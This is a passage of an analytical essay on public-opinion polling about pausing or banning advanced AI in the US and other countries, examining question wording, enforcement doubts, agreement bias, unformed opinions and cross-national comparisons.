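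Message tests are easier to find than experiments, but they measure whether people like an argument, not whether it changes their views. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports one by the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. Voters rated quotes without knowing who had said them. Of these voters, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI will improve lives through faster scientific progress and higher productivity. They split 32% to 31% on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

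Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans may be excited about limited, scientific uses of AI. The quotes don't really test this, because Altman described enormous gains to quality of life, not limited uses. The result suggests that scientific progress is a better argument for AI than a moral duty to build it. But 44% neither agreed nor disagreed with Altman, and the test didn't measure whether any of the quotes made voters less willing to slow AI down.

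None of these tests came from an AI company or an industry group. Companies may well have run their own, since it would be useful to them to know which benefits reduce support for a slowdown, but they would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

### A delayed treatment or lower pay

Respondents can easily accept "delayed breakthroughs" because they don't know which breakthroughs they would miss or whether those would have helped them. A two-year delay to a treatment for a parent's illness, or a smaller paycheck, would be harder to accept. I haven't found a published poll that names a downside like either of these when asking about a pause or slowdown.

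The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* describes specific but minor benefits. Voters considered an AI model that could write elegantly but also send scam emails, and 51% said nobody should ever develop it. 53% said the same about a model that could make riveting movies but also fake videos smearing public figures. Voters had little to lose by giving up better movies, and the harms were easy to picture, so a question about an AI that could treat cancer would test their opposition much more seriously.

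Medical benefits are probably the most persuasive ones to name. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 57% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, but only 18% expected its overall impact on the country over the next ten years to be positive. So at least 39% expected AI to benefit medical research without expecting it to be good for the country overall. These people already seem to value medical progress and worry about AI anyway, so reminding them of that progress might not change their answers, but telling them that a slowdown would take some of it away might.

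CBS News' September 2026 poll had a similar result. Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but still wanted AI development to slow down. The poll doesn't rule out an effect from that optimism, since support for slowing might have been higher without it.

It would be harder to convince respondents that slowing AI would lower their pay. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report by the polling firm Public First, found that faster science and higher productivity were the benefits people recognized most, but only 7% thought AI was likely to increase workers' wages. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 72% of voters were concerned that AI would change the job market in a way that drives down wages for people like them. If a pollster told these voters that slowing AI would reduce their pay, many would probably think the opposite was true. Some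 might support a slowdown more strongly once the question reminded them of their jobs.

A question about a delayed treatment has a different difficulty because the delay depends on what the pause covers. A halt to all advanced AI development could delay medical research, but a ban limited to superintelligence might still allow specialized drug-discovery tools. A supporter of such a ban could reasonably reject the premise that it would delay a cure expected within a few years. A delay is more plausible for cures that only superintelligence could find, but those cures are also the most speculative.

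Verasight's 2025 question would be a good starting point for a test, because it mentions neither benefits nor drawbacks and 67% favored the pause it describes. If a random half of respondents also read that the pause would delay new cancer treatments by two years, the difference in support between the groups would show how much the delay matters.

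## Asking whether a pause or ban could be enforced

A pause can delay a cancer treatment or prevent a disaster only if companies obey it. Most polls don't address this, leaving respondents to assume that the pause or ban would work. A few questions mention the law, compliance by other countries, or the chance that someone will build superhuman AI regardless. Many people doubt that restrictions would hold, but a large share of them still want restrictions.

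### What "legally enforced" adds to a question

In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,001 voters about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". AI Impacts lists the result as 49% in support and 25% opposed. Similar questions that didn't mention enforcement got slightly more support that year. YouGov's June poll found 56% in support and 20% opposed, and the April poll by Rethink Priorities (2023) found 51% in support and 25% opposed.

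YouGov also did the interviews for the institute, and the 7-point gap between its two polls is larger than the margin of error on the difference, about 4 points. But the gap may not be the effect of adding enforcement, because the questions differed in other ways. The June question was about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development, while the institute's question gave no time limit and covered advanced research. Either change could have lowered support. The gap with Rethink Priorities almost disappears among people who took a side, at 66% and 67%.

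Other answers from the AI Policy Institute's sample suggest that few people object to legal compulsion. The institute reports that 65% supported requiring advanced models to demonstrate safety before release, and 64% supported a package of compulsory licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits. Those rules would also be compulsory for companies, so the lower support for a pause probably has more to do with halting research than with compulsion. Republicans supported the pause by 2 to 1, about the same ratio as voters overall.

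Mentioning the law may even win some people over, since anyone who expects companies to ignore a voluntary pause has a reason to prefer a compulsory one. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At least 60% (74 + 86 − 100) therefore held both views.

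"Legally enforced" also leaves much unspecified, including who would inspect the laboratories and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The institute's press release calls the same measure a "legally mandated" pause, which is weaker because a law can require something that nobody enforces. No published poll question seems to cover penalties, although the Sanders–Casar bill includes prison sentences.

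### Whether China would keep an agreement

The clearest result on compliance comes from the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, which asked voters how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party "to comply with potential international agreements" limiting AI development. 74% had no trust, 14% had some, 4% had a great deal and 9% didn't know. Distrust was higher among Republicans (82%) than Democrats (66%).

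The answer options probably made distrust look more absolute than it is. Voters could choose only "great deal", "somewhat" or "no trust", so no option fit people with only a little trust. Naming the Communist Party instead of China may also have raised the figure. The poll didn't ask whether voters trusted the United States or its companies to comply, so it can't show how much of the distrust was specific to China.

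A more basic difficulty is that the New Majority question doesn't separate distrust of the Chinese government from doubt that inspections would work. An agreement can include inspections so that governments don't need to trust each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 kinds of mechanism for checking that countries comply with limits on research. The question would count someone with no trust in the Chinese government in the 74% whether they expected inspectors to catch most violations or thought that no inspection would work.

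The poll allows a rough check on whether distrust weakens support for limits. The table compares each generation's distrust with the drop in its support after the questions about China.

| Generation | No trust in Chinese compliance | Drop in support for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 89% | 21 points |
| Generation X | 83% | 19 points |
| Millennials | 65% | 10 points |
| Generation Z | 30% | 2 points |

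The more a generation distrusted China, the more its support fell. This is the closest thing to published evidence that expected cheating reduces support, but it is weak. Older voters may dislike China for many reasons, and the poll had just mentioned the possibility that China would take the lead in AI. The pattern also doesn't hold between men and women. Men were slightly more distrustful (77% to 72%), but their support fell by 12 points, compared with 19 among women.

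Even after those questions, 50% of voters wanted limits. So at least 24% of all voters (50 + 74 − 100) did not trust China to comply but still wanted the US to limit its own development. Among baby boomers and older voters, at least 41% held both views.

### Whether superhuman AI will be built anyway

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 67% of adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 23% expected something to prevent it. For expert-level AI, the figures were 75% and 15%. Bryson Gillette explains that "prevented" could mean prevented by the government or by the limits of technology, so fewer than 23% may have expected the government to stop superhuman AI.

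These forecasts don't show that people think a ban would fail. Someone might expect companies to build superhuman AI because they think Congress will never pass a ban. None of these polls asked directly whether it is too late to stop.

Since 64% of adults wanted no superhuman AI yet or ever and 67% expected someone to develop it, at least 31% must have held both views. The two can be consistent, because a person who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe may expect companies to reach that point. But if any of the 30% who said "never" also expected it to be developed, they were expecting not to get what they wanted. The published totals can't show how many people were in this position. Because 30% and 67% add up to less than 100%, the two groups might not overlap at all.

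The firm's breakdown by score on its AI quiz gives no sign that people stop supporting restraint when they expect it to fail.

| Quiz score | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Expect it to be prevented | Want no superhuman AI yet, or ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 15% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 24% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 31% | 49% |

High scorers were the most likely to expect superhuman AI and the most likely to oppose building it now. At least 49% of them held both views. The pattern was similar among people aged 55 and over, who were more likely than younger adults to want to stop or delay superhuman AI but less likely to expect it to be prevented (14% compared with 28%). One plausible reason is that people worry more about a technology they think is coming. If so, believing that superhuman AI is likely could make people more supportive of a ban but less confident that it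 would succeed.

### Who should decide, and who could enforce the decision

The same poll asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, and the Future of Life Institute describes national government agencies as "a very close second". Independent scientific organizations were third and the companies developing the technology fourth, for both expert-level and superhuman AI. But among people with low quiz scores, the companies came first.

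This ranking is a better guide to whose judgment people respect than to whom they want to enforce the rules. A scientific body can declare a system unsafe but normally has no power to fine a company or shut down a data center. Of the four, only national agencies could have that power, and Americans have little confidence in how their government will handle AI.

CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether US government policy would make sure that AI "is used in appropriate ways". 6% said it certainly would, 26% said it probably would, 47% said it probably would not and 20% said it certainly would not. 80% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 47% of Republicans said it probably or certainly would not.

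The question was about what the government *will* do, and the party gap suggests that many answers reflected opinions of the administration in office. A Democrat who thinks President Trump won't regulate AI may still have confidence in a future regulator. "Appropriate" use is also a vague standard. It could cover anything from deepfakes to cheating at school, and a government that failed to regulate any of that might still stop a handful of companies from training very large models.

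People seem to want the government to act on AI even when they have little confidence in it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. The AP-NORC results that Ortutay and Sanders describe imply that nearly half of adults, at a minimum, both disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

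In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg test this connection more directly. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the US, and used a regression model to find which traits and attitudes predicted agreement that "AI requires regulation". People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, but trust in government had no clear association with the answers. However, agreeing that AI requires regulation is easy, and trust might matter more for a ban that gives the government much greater power over companies.

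### Does doubt make support hollow?

One objection to the polls on pauses and bans is that people who support the policy are imagining a version that everyone obeys. If they also believe that China would cheat or that the government wouldn't enforce the rules, their support could collapse once a real bill came up for debate, because they would expect it to hold back law-abiding companies and leave the most reckless ones alone.

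The usual reply is that people often back laws they expect others to break. Few voters would want to legalize tax fraud just because some people get away with it. A law can deter many people even if others still break it, and it can express what a society considers wrong.

Which argument is right depends on how useful a restriction is when only some developers obey it. Suppose a voter expects a net benefit of B from a pause that every country keeps, and b, which could be negative, from a pause that only the US keeps. If p is the chance that the other countries comply, the expected benefit is pB + (1 − p)b. A voter who is sure that China would cheat puts p close to zero, so the expected benefit is roughly b.

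For tax fraud, b is clearly positive because every honest taxpayer helps. It could also be positive for an American pause if American companies are the most likely to build something dangerous soon, or if a delay gives researchers time to work on safety. The comparison with tax fraud is weakest for a permanent ban meant to prevent human extinction, because a single violator could still cause it. A voter who expects a violation would need another reason to support such a ban, such as gaining a few years.

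Distrust of China also doesn't settle the value of p. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest if losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the other drawbacks and benefits. China might then comply for selfish reasons. The paper cites the roughly 60% of Americans who supported the six-month pause in 2023 as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, but that figure is very weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership weighs the risks.

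The polls partly back the objection, since emphasizing China reduced support for limits most in the generations that trusted China least. But they don't show that support is hollow in general, because at least about a quarter of voters wanted American limits even after saying they had no trust that China would comply. No published poll seems to have asked the same people whether they support a pause, whether they expect others to obey it, and whether they would still support it if others didn't.

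### A pause by one country or by all of them

Pollsters could ask separately about a pause that binds only the US and one that binds every country, then measure the difference in support. No published poll seems to have made that comparison, although several have asked about one version or the other.

| Poll | Who would have to hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 7–11, 2023 | Not stated | 57% support a six-month pause, 22% oppose |
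| YouGov, April 3, 2023 | Not stated, after a description of a call for a worldwide pause | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| AIMS, 2023 | Not stated | 63% support a ban on AI smarter than humans |
| AIMS, 2023 | All countries | 64% support a ban on data centers large enough to train it |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | AI companies in the US | 30% say stop until their safety can be evaluated, 47% say slow down |

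YouGov's longer wording described the open letter as a call for researchers to pause "world-wide", but the question itself was only about "a six-month pause". The longer wording got 12 points more support than the plain version. That gap can't be attributed to the word "world-wide", because the longer wording also described the signatories and their fears, and it got only 61% when YouGov reused it in the April 7–11 poll. The AIMS items don't isolate the effect of the word "global" either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) shows that the item with that word is about banning data centers, while the other is about banning the AI itself.

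Quinnipiac asked what AI companies "in the U.S." should do, which makes its question the clearest of these about a halt by one country. 77% chose either stopping or slowing down. But Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents that foreign companies would carry on, so some may have assumed that those companies would stop or slow down too.

Americans have been divided when asked about international cooperation itself. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of registered voters wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats preferred coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans preferred independence. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment likewise found no clear preference among Americans between national and international rules. People might still support a pause that binds all countries, because a voter can dislike foreign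 influence over ordinary regulation and still think a halt makes sense only if China joins.

Support for international limits on AI seems firmer for weapons. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 60% thought military AI should be regulated internationally, as nuclear weapons are. CISSM (2025), a security research center at the University of Maryland, reports that majorities of both parties favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. People already know of treaties that restrict weapons, which may make another one seem realistic. Superintelligence has no such precedent, and most of those trying to build it are private companies, so these results are a poor guide to support for a worldwide ban on it.

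## Checking for agreement bias and unformed opinions

Some people who tell a pollster they support a pause have no firm view about it. They may tend to say yes to whatever the pollster proposes, which survey researchers call agreement bias, or they may make up an answer on the spot. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper about surveys in AI research, lists several causes of agreement bias, including a wish to be agreeable, a lack of motivation and guesses about what the researchers hope to hear.

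Polls on pausing AI usually describe a pause and ask respondents whether they support it. Agreeing therefore means giving the cautious answer, so agreement bias would inflate support for a pause in most of these polls.

### The same question asked both ways

The simplest check is to ask people about the opposite position too. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, respondents rated the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". Among respondents, 71% agreed with the "support" version and 37% agreed with the "oppose" version.

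If everyone had answered consistently, no more than 29% could have agreed with the "oppose" statement. The percentages agreeing with each statement add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents seem to have agreed with both. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 8-point excess is at most about 4 points.

If agreement bias added the same amount to both answers, it added 4 points to each, and the underlying split was 67% to 33%. If it added all 8 points to the "support" answer, underlying support was 63%, still a clear majority.

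This calculation assumes that everyone leaned one way or the other. But respondents used a seven-point scale, and people at its midpoint would agree with neither statement. If n% of people were truly neutral, it takes an agreement bias of (8 + n)/2 points on each statement to reach 108%.

| Truly neutral | Bias on each statement | Underlying support | Underlying opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 points | 67% | 33% |
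| 10% | 9 points | 62% | 28% |
| 20% | 14 points | 57% | 23% |
| 34% | 21 points | 50% | 16% |

Support remains a majority unless about a third of respondents were neutral. Its 34-point lead over opposition is the same in every row, because a bias that adds equally to both answers doesn't change the difference between them.

As a second check, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* gives average ratings of 4.90 for the "support" statement and 3.40 for the "oppose" statement. If the answers had mirrored each other, the "oppose" average would have been 3.10 (8 minus 4.90). Splitting the 0.30 difference evenly between the two statements lowers average support to 4.75, still well above the midpoint of 4.

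The same paper combines these two statements with one about public campaigns to slow AI, after reversing the "oppose" scores. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions go together, is 0.77 for the three items. That implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5. If most people had agreed with every statement, alpha would have been much lower because of the reversed item.

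Some people who agreed with both statements may have meant both answers, since a person can support some regulations that slow AI and oppose others. The researchers used separate statements partly to capture mixed views like this. Other respondents may have skimmed past the word "oppose". Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have published the raw answers to the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, so anyone can count how many people agreed with both statements and check whether they also agreed with other conflicting statements.

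The percentages for both statements also leave out people with no opinion, so 67% overstates support among all adults. (The 69% who supported a six-month pause in AIMS is a share of all respondents, so leaving out undecided people can't explain why it was higher than in other polls.)

Few other pollsters have included a reversed question. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under control, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. It also asked the same voters whether they supported or opposed individual proposals for federal oversight, and between 59% and 71% supported each. Agreement bias may explain part of the gap, but the statements were also easier to accept. The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which reduces the effect of careless answers but not of agreeing out of politeness.

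### Supporting approaches that conflict

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll had a different weakness because it asked respondents to rate approaches to advanced AI one at a time. As a result, some supported both "unrestricted" and "heavily regulated" development, which are much harder to reconcile than a pause and heavy regulation.

Bryson Gillette found that 52% of AI workers supported unrestricted development. At least as many supported heavily regulated development, their most popular approach, so at least 4% must have supported both. The true overlap could be far larger.

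People who scored low on the firm's AI quiz also gave conflicting answers. 39% of them supported unrestricted development, but when they had to choose one position on expert-level AI, only 21% chose development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. So at least 18% of low scorers supported unrestricted development in one question but did not accept even normal commercial development in the other.

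Low scorers were the most likely of the three quiz groups to support unrestricted development, and those who did made up 6% of all adults. Support among all adults must therefore have been between 6% and 39%.

The low scorers' answers look more like guesses than agreement bias. People who say yes to everything should have accepted more of the listed benefits and risks than high scorers did, but low scorers accepted fewer of both. Random answers pull every result toward the middle, making unpopular options look more popular and popular ones less so. Careless respondents would also have ended up in this group, because someone who clicks at random gets few quiz answers right.

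In the poll, better-informed respondents were more cautious about expert-level AI, as they were about superhuman AI. Among high scorers, 71% wanted no development of expert-level AI yet or ever, compared with 58% of moderate scorers and 45% of low scorers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if uninformed people were creating the majority for caution. Respondents had to pick a single position on this question, so nobody could reach the cautious answer just by agreeing with a proposal.

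Self-rated knowledge and quiz scores give different results. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, more than among low scorers on the quiz. Some of them may know AI well and like it. Others may have overstated their expertise, and people who tend to agree with policies in a survey may also tend to say they are experts.

More knowledge also doesn't seem to make people prefer a pause to other policies. An immediate pause ranked second among low scorers but outside the top three among high scorers, whose top choice was regulation "like pharmaceuticals". These are only rankings, so high scorers may still have supported a pause at a higher rate than low scorers.

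### Answers made up on the spot

In 2023, Elsey and Moss warned that pausing AI was a complicated and probably new topic for most respondents, and that more work was needed to make sure such questions measured "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". A pseudo-opinion is an answer from someone who had no view before being asked, and unlike agreement bias, it can favor either side.

They estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, but only 28% worried a fair amount or more about AI in daily life. At least 23% of adults therefore supported a pause while worrying about AI only a little or not at all. These views are consistent, because people often support rules on subjects they rarely think about, but many of these supporters had probably not considered a pause before.

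People have since heard much more about AI, though they don't feel much better informed. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 53% of adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, compared with 51% in April 2025. In the summer, 78% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but people can hear that much without having come across any proposal to pause its development.

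A classic survey test for pseudo-opinions is to ask about a policy that doesn't exist. If 30% of respondents support or oppose an invented law, at least some people are willing to answer without knowing anything about the subject. If far more of them support the law than oppose it, agreement bias is probably affecting their answers too.

No pollster seems to have published such a test for AI policy. It would need a carefully chosen name, because a respondent who has never heard of an "AI Safety Act" can still guess its purpose and have a real opinion about that. AIMS did use invented names to test awareness. Respondents said whether they had heard of the invented Talos Systems, Amari and "singular classifier", as well as real names such as OpenAI.

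A "don't know" option is an easier safeguard, since it lets people without a view say so. Some people would still rather guess than admit they have no opinion, so it also helps to ask how strongly people feel. In Verasight's 2025 poll, the 36% who strongly favored a temporary pause outnumbered all opponents by more than two to one. Even if every "somewhat favor" answer were a guess, supporters would keep a clear lead, though they would no longer be a majority.

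Pollsters can also test whether people change their answers after reading a counterargument. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report that 69.1% of AIMS respondents supported a six-month pause after reading the open letter's argument and 65.9% after reading its critics' argument. If most people had been reacting only to the last thing they read, the second figure should have been much lower. But the same people seem to have answered both questions, and some may have wanted to look consistent.

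Spoken answers also avoid agreement bias, because respondents have no proposal to agree with. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded themselves describing their feelings about AI. The firm classified 33% as "concerned but mixed". That suggests the concern in other polls doesn't come only from their answer options, though people can be concerned about AI without wanting a pause.

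### Interviewing people again, or letting them deliberate

Support for a six-month pause stayed at 56% or 57% in YouGov's polls from April to August 2023, but this doesn't show that people had settled views. YouGov interviewed a new sample for each poll, and the total can stay stable even if many people change their minds.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people have a firm view, with 35 for a pause and 15 against, and the other 50 flip a coin. The poll will find 60% support on average, however often it is repeated. If the pollster interviews the same 100 people twice, about 25 will change their answer, and the pollster can infer that about 50 were guessing. Guessing makes the majority look smaller here, since 70% of the people with a firm view support a pause. If more than 70% of the guessers said yes, guessing would make the majority look larger.

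There seem to be no published repeat interviews about pausing AI from 2025 or 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults a set of core AI questions in February and March 2026, and asked a similar number the same questions in June and July. But its report gives only the totals for each wave, so readers can't tell how many individuals changed their minds.

Deliberative polls give people time to form an opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups and questions competing experts, then takes the survey again. Average opinion often changes substantially. A deliberative poll therefore estimates what the public would think after deliberating, which may be very different from what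 it thinks now.

The closest recent example in the US is Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from October 2025. It compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273 to separate the effects of deliberation from those of the news. A simple comparison between groups this small has a margin of error of about 9 points. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare, so the results provide little evidence about views on a pause. Another of the lab's projects, run with AI companies, is about AI agents.

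Citizens' assemblies are less useful for estimating public support because they are small and aim to produce recommendations. In one assembly reported by the Swiss technical university EPFL (2025), 40 people spent four days drawing up 20 proposals on AI.

One group did consider a pause directly. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes five weeks of discussions among members of Project Save the World who had signed up and promised to study beforehand. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* says the group concluded that a pause would be ideal but was "unrealistic", given how quickly important projects were adopting AI. The participants were self-selected members of a campaigning organization, so their view can't be taken to represent the public's. But it suggests that deliberation could reduce support for a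 pause by convincing people that it is unrealistic, without making them less worried about AI.

### Why similar results from different pollsters help

The best reply to these doubts is that pollsters with different sponsors and methods keep finding more caution than enthusiasm. Rethink Priorities funded its own survey of Prolific users, Verasight funded its own poll of a partly random sample, and AP-NORC used a probability panel. One sponsor's wording or one panel's peculiarities are very unlikely to have produced all of these results.

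But polls that agree can still share an error, and agreement bias could affect every question that asks whether people support a pause. The most useful results therefore come from questions where the cautious answer wasn't "yes". Balara reports that 8 in 10 voters in the December 2025 Fox News poll chose careful development over rapid advancement. In a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll, 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

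These results make it hard to dismiss the public's caution as a survey artifact. They are weaker evidence of majority support for a pause, since none of the questions was about one. If agreement bias moved 4 points from opposition to support, as in the simplest reading of AIMS, correcting for it would change YouGov's plainest result from April 2023 from 57% support and 22% opposition to 53% and 26%. The Rethink Priorities result would change from 51% and 25% to 47% and 29%, short of a majority. The true correction may be smaller, because respondents in both polls could explicitly choose opposition instead of being asked to agree with a statement.

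## Comparing the United States with other countries

In September 2026, support for pausing AI development was about as high in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as in the United States. The firm Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each country one question in a poll for Politico from September 13 to 15. Molotov (2026), in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("People want to slow AI development"), reports that between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and that further work should pause to reduce the risks. Between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted work on more powerful models to continue because they expected large benefits for humanity.

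*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the American figure as 48%. That is 20 points below support for the Sanders–Casar proposal in the same month, probably because Politico's respondents could choose an attractive alternative instead of saying no. Among people who took a side, support for a pause was between 53% and 62% in every country.

The countries may not differ at all in their support for a pause. The highest and lowest of the six results were 5.7 points apart. If opinion were identical everywhere, the stated margin of error of 2.2 points would imply a gap of at least 4.5 points about one time in 20. But that margin matches the simple formula for 2,000 people, so it doesn't account for weighting. With a design effect like AP-NORC's, the threshold rises to 6.2 points. The gap in the share who wanted to continue was 9.2 points, which is harder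 to attribute to chance.

Landymore reports that 58% of Americans who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. That 14-point gap is more than twice the largest gap between countries.

The poll also asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Americans were among the most worried. About two-thirds of them saw at least a moderate risk, while the range across the six countries was 55% to 65%. In the US, 17% thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five. Yet American support for a pause was in the middle of the range, which suggests that a country's level of fear does not reliably predict how many of its people want AI development to stop.

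### British polls on AI smarter than humans

Britain has the most detailed results on a ban. YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on January 16 and 17, 2025, for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. ControlAI reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% supported prohibiting AI that could improve itself recursively, and 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment.

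At least 15% of adults therefore supported a ban on AI that could escape but not on AI smarter than humans. People may find it easier to reject a dangerous behavior than a level of ability. If Americans reason like Britons, the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on traits such as deceiving humans could be more popular than its ban on superintelligence.

ControlAI says that 73% favored "halting the quick development of superintelligence". The phrase could mean stopping development or only slowing it, and at least 13% of adults must have agreed with it without supporting the prohibition. The summary doesn't give the question's wording or the share opposed. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, as saying that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe".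 That is a conditional ban, and the 60% support for the prohibition doesn't show how many people would want it to end once someone had that proof.

YouGov ran an earlier poll for the same group, ControlAI, on October 18 and 19, 2023. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. According to the same page, 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, which may be a second description of the treaty question. A ban on deepfakes had 86% support. The 60% figures from 2023 and 2025 suggest that opinion was stable, but the 2023 question was about a treaty, which binds many countries, and the 2025 question was about a prohibition that might bind only one.

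For a more recent British survey, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), Opinium interviewed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. According to Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*, Elena Simperl, a professor at the college, concluded that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better. But King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) also reports that a majority supported regulating AI companies closely even if that slows development, much as Americans did when Gallup asked them. Simperl may be right that the public wasn't asking for a slowdown, but by September at least 45% of Britons chose a pause in Politico's poll.

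### The closest American questions

Two pairs of questions are close enough in wording to compare. YouGov did the interviews for three of the four polls, and advocacy groups paid for those three.

| Poll | Respondents | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 US voters | Regulation to prevent superintelligent AI | 63% |
| ControlAI, October 2023 | British voters | Public policy that prevents superintelligent AI from emerging | 60% |
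| AIMS, June–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Banning development of artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

The American figure is 3 points higher in both pairs. The margin of error on the difference between the last two polls is about 3.6 points before weighting, so there is no good evidence that Americans were more in favor of a ban.

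The formats may also hide a difference. The AIMS figure may leave out people with no opinion, as some of the survey's other published percentages do. If it does, and 10% of respondents had no opinion, support among all adults would be about 57%.

A different pair of questions would make Britons look far more cautious than Americans. Perrigo reports that 87% of Britons wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 65% of American voters supported a similar requirement in the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll. It is hard to believe that the two publics agree about banning superintelligence but are 22 points apart on safety tests. The polls were 18 months apart and introduced their questions differently. Selecting the right pair of questions could probably make either country look more cautious.

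### Translation, neutral answers and panels

Asking everyone the same question removes many of these problems, but translation can still change its meaning. News reports of Politico's poll show how easily a pause can become a slowdown. Molotov's headline uses a Ukrainian verb for putting on the brakes, while the article says "pause". Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most residents of six countries see AI as a threat to humanity") reports the same percentages in Russian as support for slowing AI down.

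The reports also give different versions of the opposite answer. Landymore writes that 40% of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, while Vesti.az writes that 40% thought the US shouldn't fall behind other countries even if that meant extra risk. One of them probably mixed up two questions.

These translations come from journalists rather than the questionnaires, but survey translators face the same choice of words. The choice matters because more Americans chose slowing down than stopping when Quinnipiac offered both. If the French questionnaire had used a softer word than the German one, measured support could have been many points higher in France even if opinion was the same in both countries. A common safeguard is to have a second translator translate the question back into English without seeing the original, and then compare the two English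 versions.

People in different countries may also use neutral answers differently. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the US, the UK and seven other European countries. In five of those seven, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know. If people with a view supported a ban by two to one in two countries, but 15% were neutral in one and 40% in the other, support would be 57% in the first and 40% in the second. That 17-point gap would come entirely from the difference in neutral answers.

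How pollsters find and interview people also affects the results. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used telephone interviews in countries such as Canada, France and Japan, and face-to-face interviews in others, including Brazil, India and Indonesia. Someone speaking to an interviewer may be less willing to give an answer that sounds alarmist than someone filling in a form online. In a survey like this, differences between rich and poorer countries partly reflect the difference between telephone and face-to-face interviews.

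Online panels also differ from one another. The British pollster Verian uses a probability panel. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) covers a December 2025 poll of 1,427 adults, in which 33% overall and 65% of those aged 65 and over never used AI tools. The sample still needed heavy correction, because people who hadn't voted in the last general election made up 27% of it but 46% of the target population. Each of them therefore counted as about 1.7 people.

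One country could appear more cautious than another only because its random panel has the right share of people who never use AI, while the other country's opt-in panel has too few. The Future of Life Institute's poll gives some reason to expect this, since an immediate pause was especially popular among Americans who had never used AI tools. Verian didn't ask about a pause or ban, so its poll can't show how large the effect would be in Britain.

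### Is restraint peculiar to rich English-speaking countries?

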